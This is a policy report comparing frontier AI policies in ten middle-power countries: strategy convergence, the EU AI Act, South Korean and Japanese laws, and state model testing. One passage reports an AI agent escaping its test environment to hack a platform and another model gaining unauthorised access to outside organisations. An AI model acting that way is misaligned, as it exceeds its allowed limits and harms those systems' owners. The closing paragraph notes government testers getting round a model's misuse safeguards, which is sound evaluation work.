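# National AI policies beyond the United States and China: how much they differ, and how to judge whether a state's frontier AI policy is coherent

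## What national AI policy covers and what would count as a real difference

National AI policy is the set of laws, budgets, public bodies and agreements through which a government tries to shape how people build, buy and use artificial intelligence in its country. Regulation is the most familiar part, but governments now also invest in infrastructure, data, talent and models of their own, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They usually start with a national AI strategy, a government document specifically about AI that covers the whole country. Nearly a hundred countries have published one. Because the most capable models come from a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, almost every government is making policy for a technology whose most advanced versions are developed outside its jurisdiction. This raises the question of how much these policies differ.

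### Models and compute

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software or describing a photograph. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine its output for any given input. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this happens in several stages, during which the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer or a piece of work.

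Training and inference both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and power needed to run them, but they place different demands on a country. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster for a single stretch, sometimes more than 100 days by Stanford HAI's figures, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. Each answer can also take more compute than it used to, because models do better on hard problems in mathematics, software and science when developers let them work through intermediate steps first. A country that will never train a leading model still needs a source of inference compute.

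A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. Legislators prefer a fixed threshold. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the elementary calculations used in training. Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly, because a model that crosses one stays above it long after better models have overtaken it.

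Most users reach the leading models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets their software send requests to and receive answers from computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counted in 2025, developers offered 45 through an API. The main alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy, so open weights matter to a government worried about losing access. But a copy is of little use without chips to run it on, and the best closed models have stayed ahead of open-weight ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put the lag at less than a year.

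### Where the compute and the developers are

The research group Epoch AI uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), citing the same research, reports that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18%, but it relies more on weaker ones.

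*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, puts the combined US and Chinese share of AI data-centre capacity above 90%, with roughly 75% American and 15% Chinese. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts their combined share of frontier compute at about 90%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports the same 75% and 15% shares, but its dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The newer customs-based estimate leaves about 18% for the other 190 or so countries, which is still a small share but almost double the older remainder. The two estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

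The making of models is about as lopsided. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a curator's judgement and takes in models well short of the frontier. At the very top the rest of the world disappears: all fifty of the highest-ranked models are American or Chinese, by the count in *Sovereign by necessity?*

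Writers on AI policy call the better-placed of the remaining states middle powers, but they disagree on which states qualify. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) applies the term to countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still aim to influence how AI develops. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power as a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rules give it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. France and Canada are their boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train general-purpose models, but both are estimated to fall below California's compute threshold.

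For comparing policies, it is better to define a middle power more simply, as any state other than the United States and China with enough wealth and institutions to choose its own AI policy. A country's status then does not change when one of its companies finishes a larger training run. Under either definition, these states must all govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. Many governments call their response "sovereign AI", a loose label for policies meant to give a state more control over the AI it depends on.

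### Four layers of a policy

Scholars of public administration faced this comparison problem long before AI. From the 1980s onwards, governments across the developed world announced much the same management reforms, but experts disagreed about whether the countries were actually becoming more alike. Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, argued that much of the disagreement came from a muddled idea of convergence. Governments can converge in what they talk about, what they publicly decide, how their organisations work and what results they get, and convergence at one of these stages does not guarantee convergence at the next.

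Pollitt's example is the citizen's charter, a published statement of the standards that users of public services can expect. Britain adopted one in 1991, France in 1992, and Belgium and Italy in 1993. All four would look the same in a table of adoptions, but the Italian charter made so little impression that the government relaunched it in 1995, and most Italians surveyed in 1998 could not remember hearing of it.

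AI policy divides in the same way, into what a government says, what it funds or enacts, what it carries out, and what results. Two governments might each promise their researchers a national AI supercomputer and vote the money for it. University teams in one country might be running jobs on the machine within two years, while the hall in the other stands empty because the grid operator has no spare capacity. The two governments would match in what they said and funded, but differ in what they carried out.

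Published comparisons rarely go into that much detail. Pollitt complained that international tables marked each country's reforms with an asterisk, when nobody could tell whether one asterisk was equal to another. Schwab and colleagues make a similar complaint about current AI policy inventories, which often record that an instrument exists but not what duties it imposes, on whom, or with what legal force. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) goes further and sorts policy measures by whether a government funds, restricts, monitors, requires or facilitates something, or merely aspires to it. This separates the first layer from the second very well, but assessing the third requires other evidence, such as the number of chips installed, inspectors hired and hours of computing time provided.

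The fourth layer also takes time to assess. Pollitt reports a consensus that the results of a major administrative reform take three years or more to show, and much current AI policy is newer than that.

### A test for meaningful differences

Policies can differ on every layer in ways that no developer or user would ever notice. For frontier AI, a difference is meaningful if it changes at least one of these:

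- what a frontier developer may do;
- what compute domestic users can obtain;
- what the state can do if foreign supply stops.

A binding duty to test a model before release meets the first criterion, but a declaration of ethical principles that developers can ignore without consequence does not. Other rules are harder to classify. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that companies can comply with AI law market by market, selling the same model everywhere but attaching more documentation for European customers. A rule that companies can satisfy this way changes their paperwork more than their conduct. Schwab and colleagues also relay the reply that the safety measures in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere. The two arguments lead to opposite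 conclusions about whether the same European rule matters outside Europe.

For compute, the test depends on whether a laboratory, a start-up or a ministry in the country can get the computing time it needs. A supercomputer's location does not settle who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that customers reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services. The nationality of companies is no better a guide. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record which of them a country takes part in. Switzerland takes part in nine through companies headquartered there, but in only one through production and operations on its soil. For Vietnam, the figures are one and four. Neither kind of link by itself gives a government control.

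The third item was largely hypothetical until June 2026, when a United States directive suspended foreign access to some American frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the directive took effect within days, faster than any procurement process could respond. A state that already has open-weight models, chips to run them on and staff who can make the switch is better prepared for such a suspension than one that has only a contract. Song and colleagues want governments to keep a credible fallback for critical services such as health care and national security. They also think that most countries neither need to replicate frontier-scale capability nor could do so. The fallback to look for in a national policy is therefore a modest one.

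The test gives no credit for using AI well. Song and colleagues expect national competitiveness to depend on wide deployment at least as much as on building models. The analyst Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, thinks middle powers can achieve most by governing deployment. A country whose hospitals and tax offices use foreign models skilfully may gain more than one with a large new data centre. The test therefore suits frontier AI policy, but it would be a poor measure of AI policy in general.

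### Choice and circumstance

A difference between countries can be meaningful even if the present government's decisions did little to cause it. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records that South Korea has Samsung and SK Hynix, which supply memory for AI systems. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that cutting-edge chips require. Like population and wealth, these companies affect how much a policy can achieve, but it would be a mistake to credit them to a recent AI strategy.

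One rough way to check whether a policy reflects choice or circumstance is to look for a country with similar means that acted differently. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are both small and rich, and neither hosts a frontier developer. The Emirates secured American frontier compute by accepting export controls and limits on collaboration with China, Song and colleagues report, while Singapore deals with both the Western and the Chinese ecosystems. This difference looks like a choice, though probably not a pure one, since the Emirates have land and energy for very large data centres and Singapore is short of both. Choice and circumstance also become harder to separate over time, because an earlier government may have paid for the industry that a later one inherits.

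### The ten countries

This report compares the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Denmark, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. All ten have the money and institutions to choose their own AI policy, and they start from quite different positions.

France, the Netherlands and Denmark are all members of the European Union, whose AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, so most of the differences between them must lie in money, computing power, domestic models or alliances. France has the model developer Mistral, and the Netherlands has a place in the chip industry. Denmark has neither. It is included because *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), a study by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, describes it as an early mover with an extensive public strategy and the resources to carry it out. Switzerland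 lies among EU members but is not one, which makes it the closest available to a control case. By Stanford HAI's count, it and Singapore lead the world in AI researchers and developers per head. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, combines light regulation with a state-backed AI Security Institute that tests frontier models. It is an awkward case because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.

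Canada is in the set because it is home to Cohere and is a close ally and neighbour of the United States, the main supplier. Japan is a large economy where SoftBank, Fujitsu, NEC and other firms run or plan their own computing clusters. South Korea ranked third in notable models in 2025, but a single company, LG, produced four of them, which suggests that the country's result partly reflects the industry it already had. Singapore and the Emirates represent the two responses to rivalry between the United States and China described earlier.

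The set is weighted heavily towards wealthy countries. Schwab and colleagues warn that a definition based on economic advancement leaves out some of the most active legislators. They cite Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Findings about these ten countries may not hold for the others that have published a strategy.

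## How similar the published strategies are

What a government says is the easiest of the four layers of policy to compare, because most governments with an AI policy have published it as a strategy. But counts of the strategies vary widely. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched all 205 UN member and non-member states and found 95 with a national AI strategy by the end of 2025 and another 30 still preparing one. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), published nine months later, gives the total only as over 60.

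Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Faveri and Bhasin select documents by scope rather than title, so they count action plans and policy frameworks but exclude plans for a single sector, such as Canada's AI strategy for its own civil service, and digital strategies with a chapter on AI. Their total also includes ten countries whose strategies they could not obtain.

### What most strategies have in common

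Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies available in English. They sorted the contents into goals (what the policy should achieve), approaches (how to achieve it) and principles (the standards to respect while doing so). They drew the list of codes from the strategies, then reread each strategy, marked each code as present or absent, and copied out the passages that supported the codes they found. Where a government had published both an original and an update, they coded both. Their appendix lists only 63 countries with an accessible English text, so some countries count more than once.

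The table below shows some of their results. The last column, calculated here from their counts, gives the chance that two strategies picked at random either both contain an element or both lack it.

| Element | Type | Strategies (of 74) | Chance that two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 | 92% |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 | 85% |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 | 71% |
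| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 | 68% |
| Building capacity through research and development | Goal | 56 | 63% |
| Building capacity through skills | Goal | 49 | 55% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 57% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 68% |

Each percentage is the probability that two strategies, drawn at random with replacement, either both contain an element or both lack it. If a share *p* of strategies contains the element, both draws contain it with probability *p*² and both lack it with probability (1 − *p*)², which add up to 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). For research support, *p* is 71/74, or about 0.96, and the result is 92%. For human rights, *p* is about 0.31 and the result is 57%. The minimum is 50%, which occurs when exactly half the strategies contain the element, so governments are close to maximum disagreement on whether human rights should be a goal of AI policy.

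Two strategies picked at random agree on skills only 55% of the time, slightly less often than on human rights, although Faveri and Bhasin describe investment in knowledge and skills as a matter of "large consensus" and human rights as a point of divergence. Strategies also agree when they both leave something out, so the level of agreement on national security, which 59 strategies omit, is exactly the same as on becoming an AI leader, which 59 include. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that most strategies omit national security because governments may deal with AI and security in separate documents, as Canada did in its 2026 defence industrial strategy.

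The human rights figure of 23 counts only strategies that make human rights a goal of policy. The codebook also lists human rights separately, as a principle for using AI. A government that pursues growth while promising to respect rights would count only under the principle.

Faveri and Bhasin call the overall pattern "divergence-within-convergence", an idea they take from Howlett and Rayner's 2006 study of European natural-resource policy. Governments in that study shared high-level language but chose different policy instruments. The AI strategies look similar in some respects. Although 68 endorse ethical AI, fewer than 35 mention human dignity, and fewer than 30 emphasise legislation or plan to consult the public.

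The counts fit the idea that governments share the commitments almost nobody opposes and split over those that are politically difficult better than the idea that they agree on ends and differ on means. Research support, the most widely shared element, is a means, while human rights and national security, which are less widely shared, are ends. Broad coding categories also make the strategies look more alike. Faveri and Bhasin put Egypt's research platform for industry and universities under the same heading as Ireland's collaborative networks, and a national supercomputer could go there too.

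### Whether the strategies are becoming more alike

Strategies can be similar without converging, because convergence means becoming more similar over time. Convergence is horizontal between governments at the same level, such as Japan and Canada, and vertical between levels of one hierarchy, such as Denmark and the European Union.

Researchers also measure the degree, direction and scope of convergence. The usual measure of degree is sigma convergence, a fall over time in the spread of countries' policies around their average (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation). Direction is whether that average moves towards stricter or laxer rules, and scope is the number of jurisdictions affected. If ten countries with very different testing rules all dropped them, sigma convergence would be complete, the direction would be downward and the scope would be ten.

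For an element that is either present or absent, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is *p*(1 − *p*), which also appears in the agreement formula. Sigma convergence on such an element therefore means that the chance of agreement rises. As a new idea spreads, strategies become less alike until half of them include it, and more alike after that. For example, when an element spreads from a tenth of strategies to half of them, the chance of agreement falls from 82% to 50%.

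Faveri and Bhasin explain sigma convergence but do not calculate it. They add up the codes for each publication year and track the totals, generally treating a rise as convergence. But the totals also depend on how many strategies came out that year. Their sample has 18 strategies from 2019, six from 2023 and 12 from 2024, so an element that appeared in half the strategies every year would score nine, three and six, which on a graph looks like a fall and then a recovery. They acknowledge the problem but decided against yearly percentages because some years have so few strategies. With only three from 2017, a code could easily come out at 0% or 100%.

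Grouping the years would get around this. The sample has 35 strategies from 2017 to 2020 and 39 from 2021 to 2025, enough for a rough before-and-after comparison. On research support and ethical use, though, the strategies had little room to converge after 2020, because they were already alike. Only three strategies in the whole sample lack research support, so even if all three were early ones, at least 91% of the early strategies had it. The same calculation gives a minimum of 83% for ethical use.

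Economic goals are different because as few as 57% of the early strategies might have aimed at AI leadership. The accelerating convergence that Faveri and Bhasin report for these goals could therefore be real, but the yearly totals cannot establish it.

The vertical comparison is between national strategies and those of three regional groups. The strategies of African Union members are the closest to their regional strategy, which lacks only two of the goals found in the national ones. EU members' strategies largely match the European Commission's on economic goals and regulation, but mention human rights and national security more often and diversity less. The Nordic and Baltic countries' strategies share some broad values with their regional strategy, but rather few concrete measures.

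Faveri and Bhasin compare EU members' strategies with the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of 2025, which they treat as the EU's regional strategy. Only five of the 74 national strategies date from 2025, so most member states wrote theirs before the plan existed. Any resemblance to it must have another source, perhaps the Commission's earlier plan of 2018.

### Clusters that cross the familiar blocs

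Commentators often sort national policies by their closeness to an American model based on innovation, a European one based on regulation or a Chinese one led by the state. In their article *How countries write their AI futures* (May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers tested this against the strategies of 56 countries. They took each country's most recent flagship strategy from x.Machina, an open-access catalogue of AI governance documents that they founded, and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scoring does not rely on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly even if they use different vocabulary.

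Grouping countries with similar scores produced four clusters. Antoine and Chalmers name eight of the ten countries compared here, and these eight are spread across all four clusters.

| Cluster | Countries from the comparison set | Some other members |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United Kingdom, Denmark | United States, Australia, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | France, Canada, South Korea | Germany, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia |
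| Balanced, with the economy and public services | Japan, Singapore | China, India, Estonia |
| Light treatment of all eight themes | United Arab Emirates | Finland, Cyprus, Malawi |

None of the familiar American, European and Chinese models matches a cluster. The United States shares a cluster with Australia and Britain, as expected, but also with Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Among EU members, France and Germany are in one cluster and Denmark, Italy and Sweden are in another. China's cluster includes India and Japan, which are not usually seen as following a Chinese model.

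These results are compatible with the near-unanimity that Faveri and Bhasin found. Two strategies can both promise ethical AI even if one spends a paragraph on it and the other spends three chapters. Antoine and Chalmers measure that difference in emphasis, which a count of 1s and 0s leaves out.

A strategy's emphasis is still a poor guide to how a country treats frontier AI. The French and Danish strategies are in different clusters, but the EU's AI Act applies in both countries. The Emirates' strategy touches only lightly on every theme, yet the government secured American frontier compute.

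Maps of national AI strategies can vary between studies. *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023) rated 34 countries high, medium or low on six aspects of their plans. The United States was high on all six and Canada low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical ratings, but there are 729 possible combinations of ratings, so exact matches would be rare even among fairly similar plans. One of the pairs was Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, which Antoine and Chalmers now put in different clusters.

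In *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*, Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) did find regional groups when they applied a topic model, a statistical method that looks for words that tend to occur together, to the national plans of 54 countries. The groups were an EU cluster, an East Asian one, a Latin American one led by Spain and one under British influence. Neighbouring governments may share vocabulary more than priorities, which would explain why these groups disappear when Antoine and Chalmers score themes instead of words.

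### Why the methods disagree

How similar the strategies look depends heavily on which document represents each country. Antoine and Chalmers used the American action plan of 2025, and they note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026, which are shorter and narrower, would have put the United States elsewhere on their map. Faveri and Bhasin include old strategies alongside their replacements, so their totals mix governments' goals from 2018 with their current ones.

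Singapore shows how much the choice matters. Clingendael studied four countries closely and found that Singapore put a strong emphasis on safety, standards and guidelines. Antoine and Chalmers put Singapore in a cluster with no strong lean towards ethics and regulation. Both could be right if Singapore sets out most of its safety work in guidelines and testing programmes rather than in its main strategy. A comparison based on the main strategy alone would then miss the part of Singapore's policy that matters most to a model developer.

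Faveri and Bhasin left out strategies not written in English, which also affects the results. They put the number excluded at 11, but their appendix marks 20 countries as excluded for this reason. These include Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay, so the sample has few Latin American countries. Switzerland, the control case for EU influence, is also missing. Governments may write their English versions partly for foreign investors and allies, and if so, an English-only sample will overrepresent ambitions to lead the world.

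Translation is slower, but it works. For *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) hired professional translators for the Gulf states' Arabic documents, had the results translated back into Arabic as a check, and kept a glossary of AI terms in both languages.

A 1 in a dataset also doesn't show how much weight a policy carries, because it can stand for either a passing sentence or a funded programme. Pollitt complained about the same problem with asterisks. Scores for emphasis are better, but they still measure only what is written in a strategy.

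Even with the same documents, different methods give different results. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations texts on AI in four ways:

- Five experts read the texts closely and picked up assumptions and relationships that the texts left implicit, some of which the AI models missed.
- A topic model produced 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them.
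- A customised version of GPT-4 produced 713 codes with quotations, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes.
- An automated script that sent each document to a GPT model produced 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine.

All four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation, but differed in how finely they divided them. For the automated script, the researchers' rules for merging themes determined the final number. The four clusters of national strategies probably deserve the same caution. A different method would likely still show that France and Denmark emphasise different things, but it might not produce four clusters.

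*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) rates how well the goals and instruments in national strategies fit together. Any such rating has the same limits as the texts it is based on.

### Four explanations for the similarity

Governments could have ended up with similar strategies in several ways. Officials told to write a strategy may have read the existing ones and imitated them. Governments may have competed for the same researchers and investors, so that none wanted to offer less than its rivals. A powerful state or a regional body may have put pressure on them. Or governments facing the same problem may have reached the same answer independently. Faveri and Bhasin think the pattern fits early movers having influenced the rest, since Canada, China and Finland all published strategies in 2017 and others followed. But they say the causes remain underexplored.

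The most widely shared elements are the least useful for choosing between these explanations. All four predict that governments will support research, and 71 of 74 strategies do, so there is hardly any variation to explain. It would be more informative to look at elements that closer to half of governments have adopted, such as investment in skills, and examine which governments adopted them and when.

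Imitation should leave traces in the text, such as borrowed phrases, citations of foreign strategies, and measures that suit the original country better than the borrower. Faveri and Bhasin suspect that African governments with few AI specialists used the African Union's strategy as a template. Comparing passages from the national strategies with the African Union's could test this.

If competition is causing policies to converge, they should converge most on measures that attract mobile people and companies, such as research funding, visas and quick permits for data centres. A government's changes should also follow soon after a rival's. Where countries compete through regulation, rules may become laxer on average, which is one reason to record the direction of convergence as well as its degree.

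If outside pressure shapes national strategies, it would most affect the countries most exposed to it. EU members would adopt an idea after the Commission does, and Switzerland would adopt it later or not at all. Neither Faveri and Bhasin's coded sample nor the 34 countries that Denford and colleagues studied includes Switzerland, so neither dataset can test this. The x.Machina clusters are some evidence against outside pressure on the content of strategies. If the United States, the EU and China dictated that content, their partners' strategies would resemble theirs, but many do not. Pressure could still be strong on laws and trade deals, which the clusters do not cover.

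If the cause is a shared problem, governments should respond at about the same time whether or not their officials have been in contact. The busiest year in Faveri and Bhasin's sample was 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so alarm or excitement about chatbots cannot explain that peak. It might explain some of the 12 strategies from 2024, but that total includes updates as well as first strategies. Earlier advances in machine learning could also have been a shared problem in 2019, so the dates are consistent with both imitation and independent response.

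### Frontier models and compute in the coding schemes

Faveri and Bhasin's codebook has no code for frontier models or access to compute. The closest codes are "infrastructure development", split into public and private, and a general code for safety and security. A data centre full of AI chips and a rural broadband scheme could both count as infrastructure. Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding codes for compute access, sovereign data infrastructure and AI safety frameworks, because newer strategies give these subjects more weight.

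Canada's new strategy, *AI for All*, shows how quickly the older codes are going out of date. According to the policy database of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, the strategy was published in June 2026, and one of its six pillars is building sovereign AI infrastructure and research capabilities. It came out too late to be included in Faveri and Bhasin's sample.

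The cluster studies have the same gap. Antoine and Chalmers score data and innovation but have no separate theme for compute or models. None of the six aspects that Denford and colleagues rated covers either.

MIT's *AI Governance Map* comes closer to comparing which models policies cover. It uses a language model to check about 1,000 documents for ten technical terms that define which AI systems a document covers. But as MIT warns, most of the documents are American, in English and at the federal level, so the map doesn't help much in comparing, say, Denmark with Japan.

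For compute, the most useful scheme is Liu and Turobov's, which divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, including chip design and data-centre capacity. They checked 117 policy documents against it. About a third of all the references they found were to four elements: public investment, standards and governance bodies, data governance, and national or specialised datasets. About 45 elements, a third of the total, never came up. Policies tend to mention familiar end products, such as large language models, but not the materials, packaging and networking hardware they depend on.

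This finer scheme also shows differences that a single code for infrastructure would miss. Japan's documents focus on the equipment layer of the supply chain, Qatar's on data and Malaysia's on expanding chip fabrication. But readers cannot tell from a policy that mentions chips or data centres how much compute anyone in the country can get.

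## Rules for frontier developers and the capacity to test their models

Laws are easier to compare than strategies, because legislators have to state who must do what and what happens if they don't. Only four of the ten countries have binding duties for developers of the largest models. France, the Netherlands and Denmark have them through the European Union's AI Act, and South Korea through its AI Basic Act. Japan's AI law has no penalties. The United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have no general AI statute and rely on existing law, guidance and voluntary testing.

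### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two tiers of duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

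A developer finds out whether its model belongs in the upper tier by adding up the compute used in training. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, and can try to show that the model is an exception. The Commission can place models below the threshold in the upper tier, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

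Article 55 requires developers of these models to:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

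Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that the AI Office published in July 2025. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, according to the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act*. A developer that does not sign the voluntary code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its legal duties.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission supervises these models instead of national authorities, so a frontier developer deals with the same regulator in France, the Netherlands and Denmark.

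The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, mainly to simplify it. The amendment postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but it tightens supervision of frontier developers. When a company builds a product such as a chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office now generally supervises the product as well as the model. Its officials can inspect the company's premises in the EU, order access to the product and make the company's promises legally binding. If the company resists, they can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

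The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. In September a spokesman for the Commission told reporters that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

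The first difficult cases came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

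It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question also raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a narrow reading, a developer has no duties under Article 55 until it puts the model on the market. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and that provision would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The answer also affects how early the Commission can intervene. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading.

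### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It also uses training compute to identify the largest models, but the government's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's extra duties but not South Korea's. The decree also sets conditions about how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and safety.

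Under Article 32, developers of models that meet these conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. They must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report what they have done to the Minister of Science and ICT.

Other duties depend on how companies use AI. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on generative AI and label its output. They have further duties, including human oversight, for "high-impact" uses in fields such as health care, energy and lending.

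The Act applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users. A company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or a daily average of at least a million Korean users.

The penalties are far smaller than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. For the developer with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum would be €600 million, more than 30,000 times as much. The minister can fine a company for breaching Article 32 only if it disobeys an order to stop or correct the breach. An order to suspend a service could cost a large developer far more than the fine, so the power to give orders is probably the stronger part of the law.

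Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, has no compute threshold and no tier for frontier models. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. Article 7 directs companies to cooperate with the government's AI measures. Under Article 16, the government investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can respond with guidance and advice. The Act also created a cabinet AI headquarters, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan.

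A developer that ignores this advice breaks no specific rule and faces no fine. Officials could still publicise its conduct, and companies in Japan often take informal guidance from ministries seriously. The effect on an American developer with few staff in Tokyo is harder to predict. The EU's law clearly makes a meaningful difference to what a frontier developer may do, South Korea's makes a smaller one and Japan's makes almost none.

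### Countries without an AI statute

The United Kingdom leaves AI to its existing regulators, which apply laws on data protection, online safety and consumer rights. According to Clingendael, several draft AI bills were on hold as of April 2026, including one to create a central AI Authority. Clingendael describes AI regulation in the country as virtually absent, which is true of rules for frontier models but too strong for British law in general. For example, the operator of a chatbot that leaks personal data can face a large fine under data protection law.

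Canada came closer to legislating. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated high-impact systems, but the bill died when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Evan Solomon, appointed AI minister later that year, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. Companies that sign Canada's 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI promise to assess risks and test their systems before release.

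Singapore publishes detailed guidance instead of legislating, so developers can ignore it without penalty. Its 2024 framework for generative AI covers testing, incident reporting and security, and the government supplies open-source tools for running the tests.

Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change its laws sector by sector where necessary. The government told officials to prepare a draft for consultation by the end of 2026. The convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it is unlikely to lead to rules like those in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Swiss, British and Canadian developers must still obey that Act if they release a model in the EU.

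The Emirates adopted an AI charter in 2024, but its principles are not binding. The firmest conditions on frontier AI in the country are the American export controls that the government accepted in return for compute. In November 2026 the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom also signed. The declaration does not set rules for how developers test their models.

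### Who tests the models

A government that wants to check a developer's safety claims needs access to the model, people who know how to test it and some way to act on the results. The UK AI Security Institute has unusually good access and expertise but no legal powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and opened as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In 2025 it reported having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

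The institute tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. For example, it and its American counterpart tested the abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in biology, cyberattack and software development. They also tried to get round the model's safeguards against misuse, and succeeded in most of their attempts. Anthropic alone decided whether and when to release the model. It released it in October 2024, and the institutes published their results in November.

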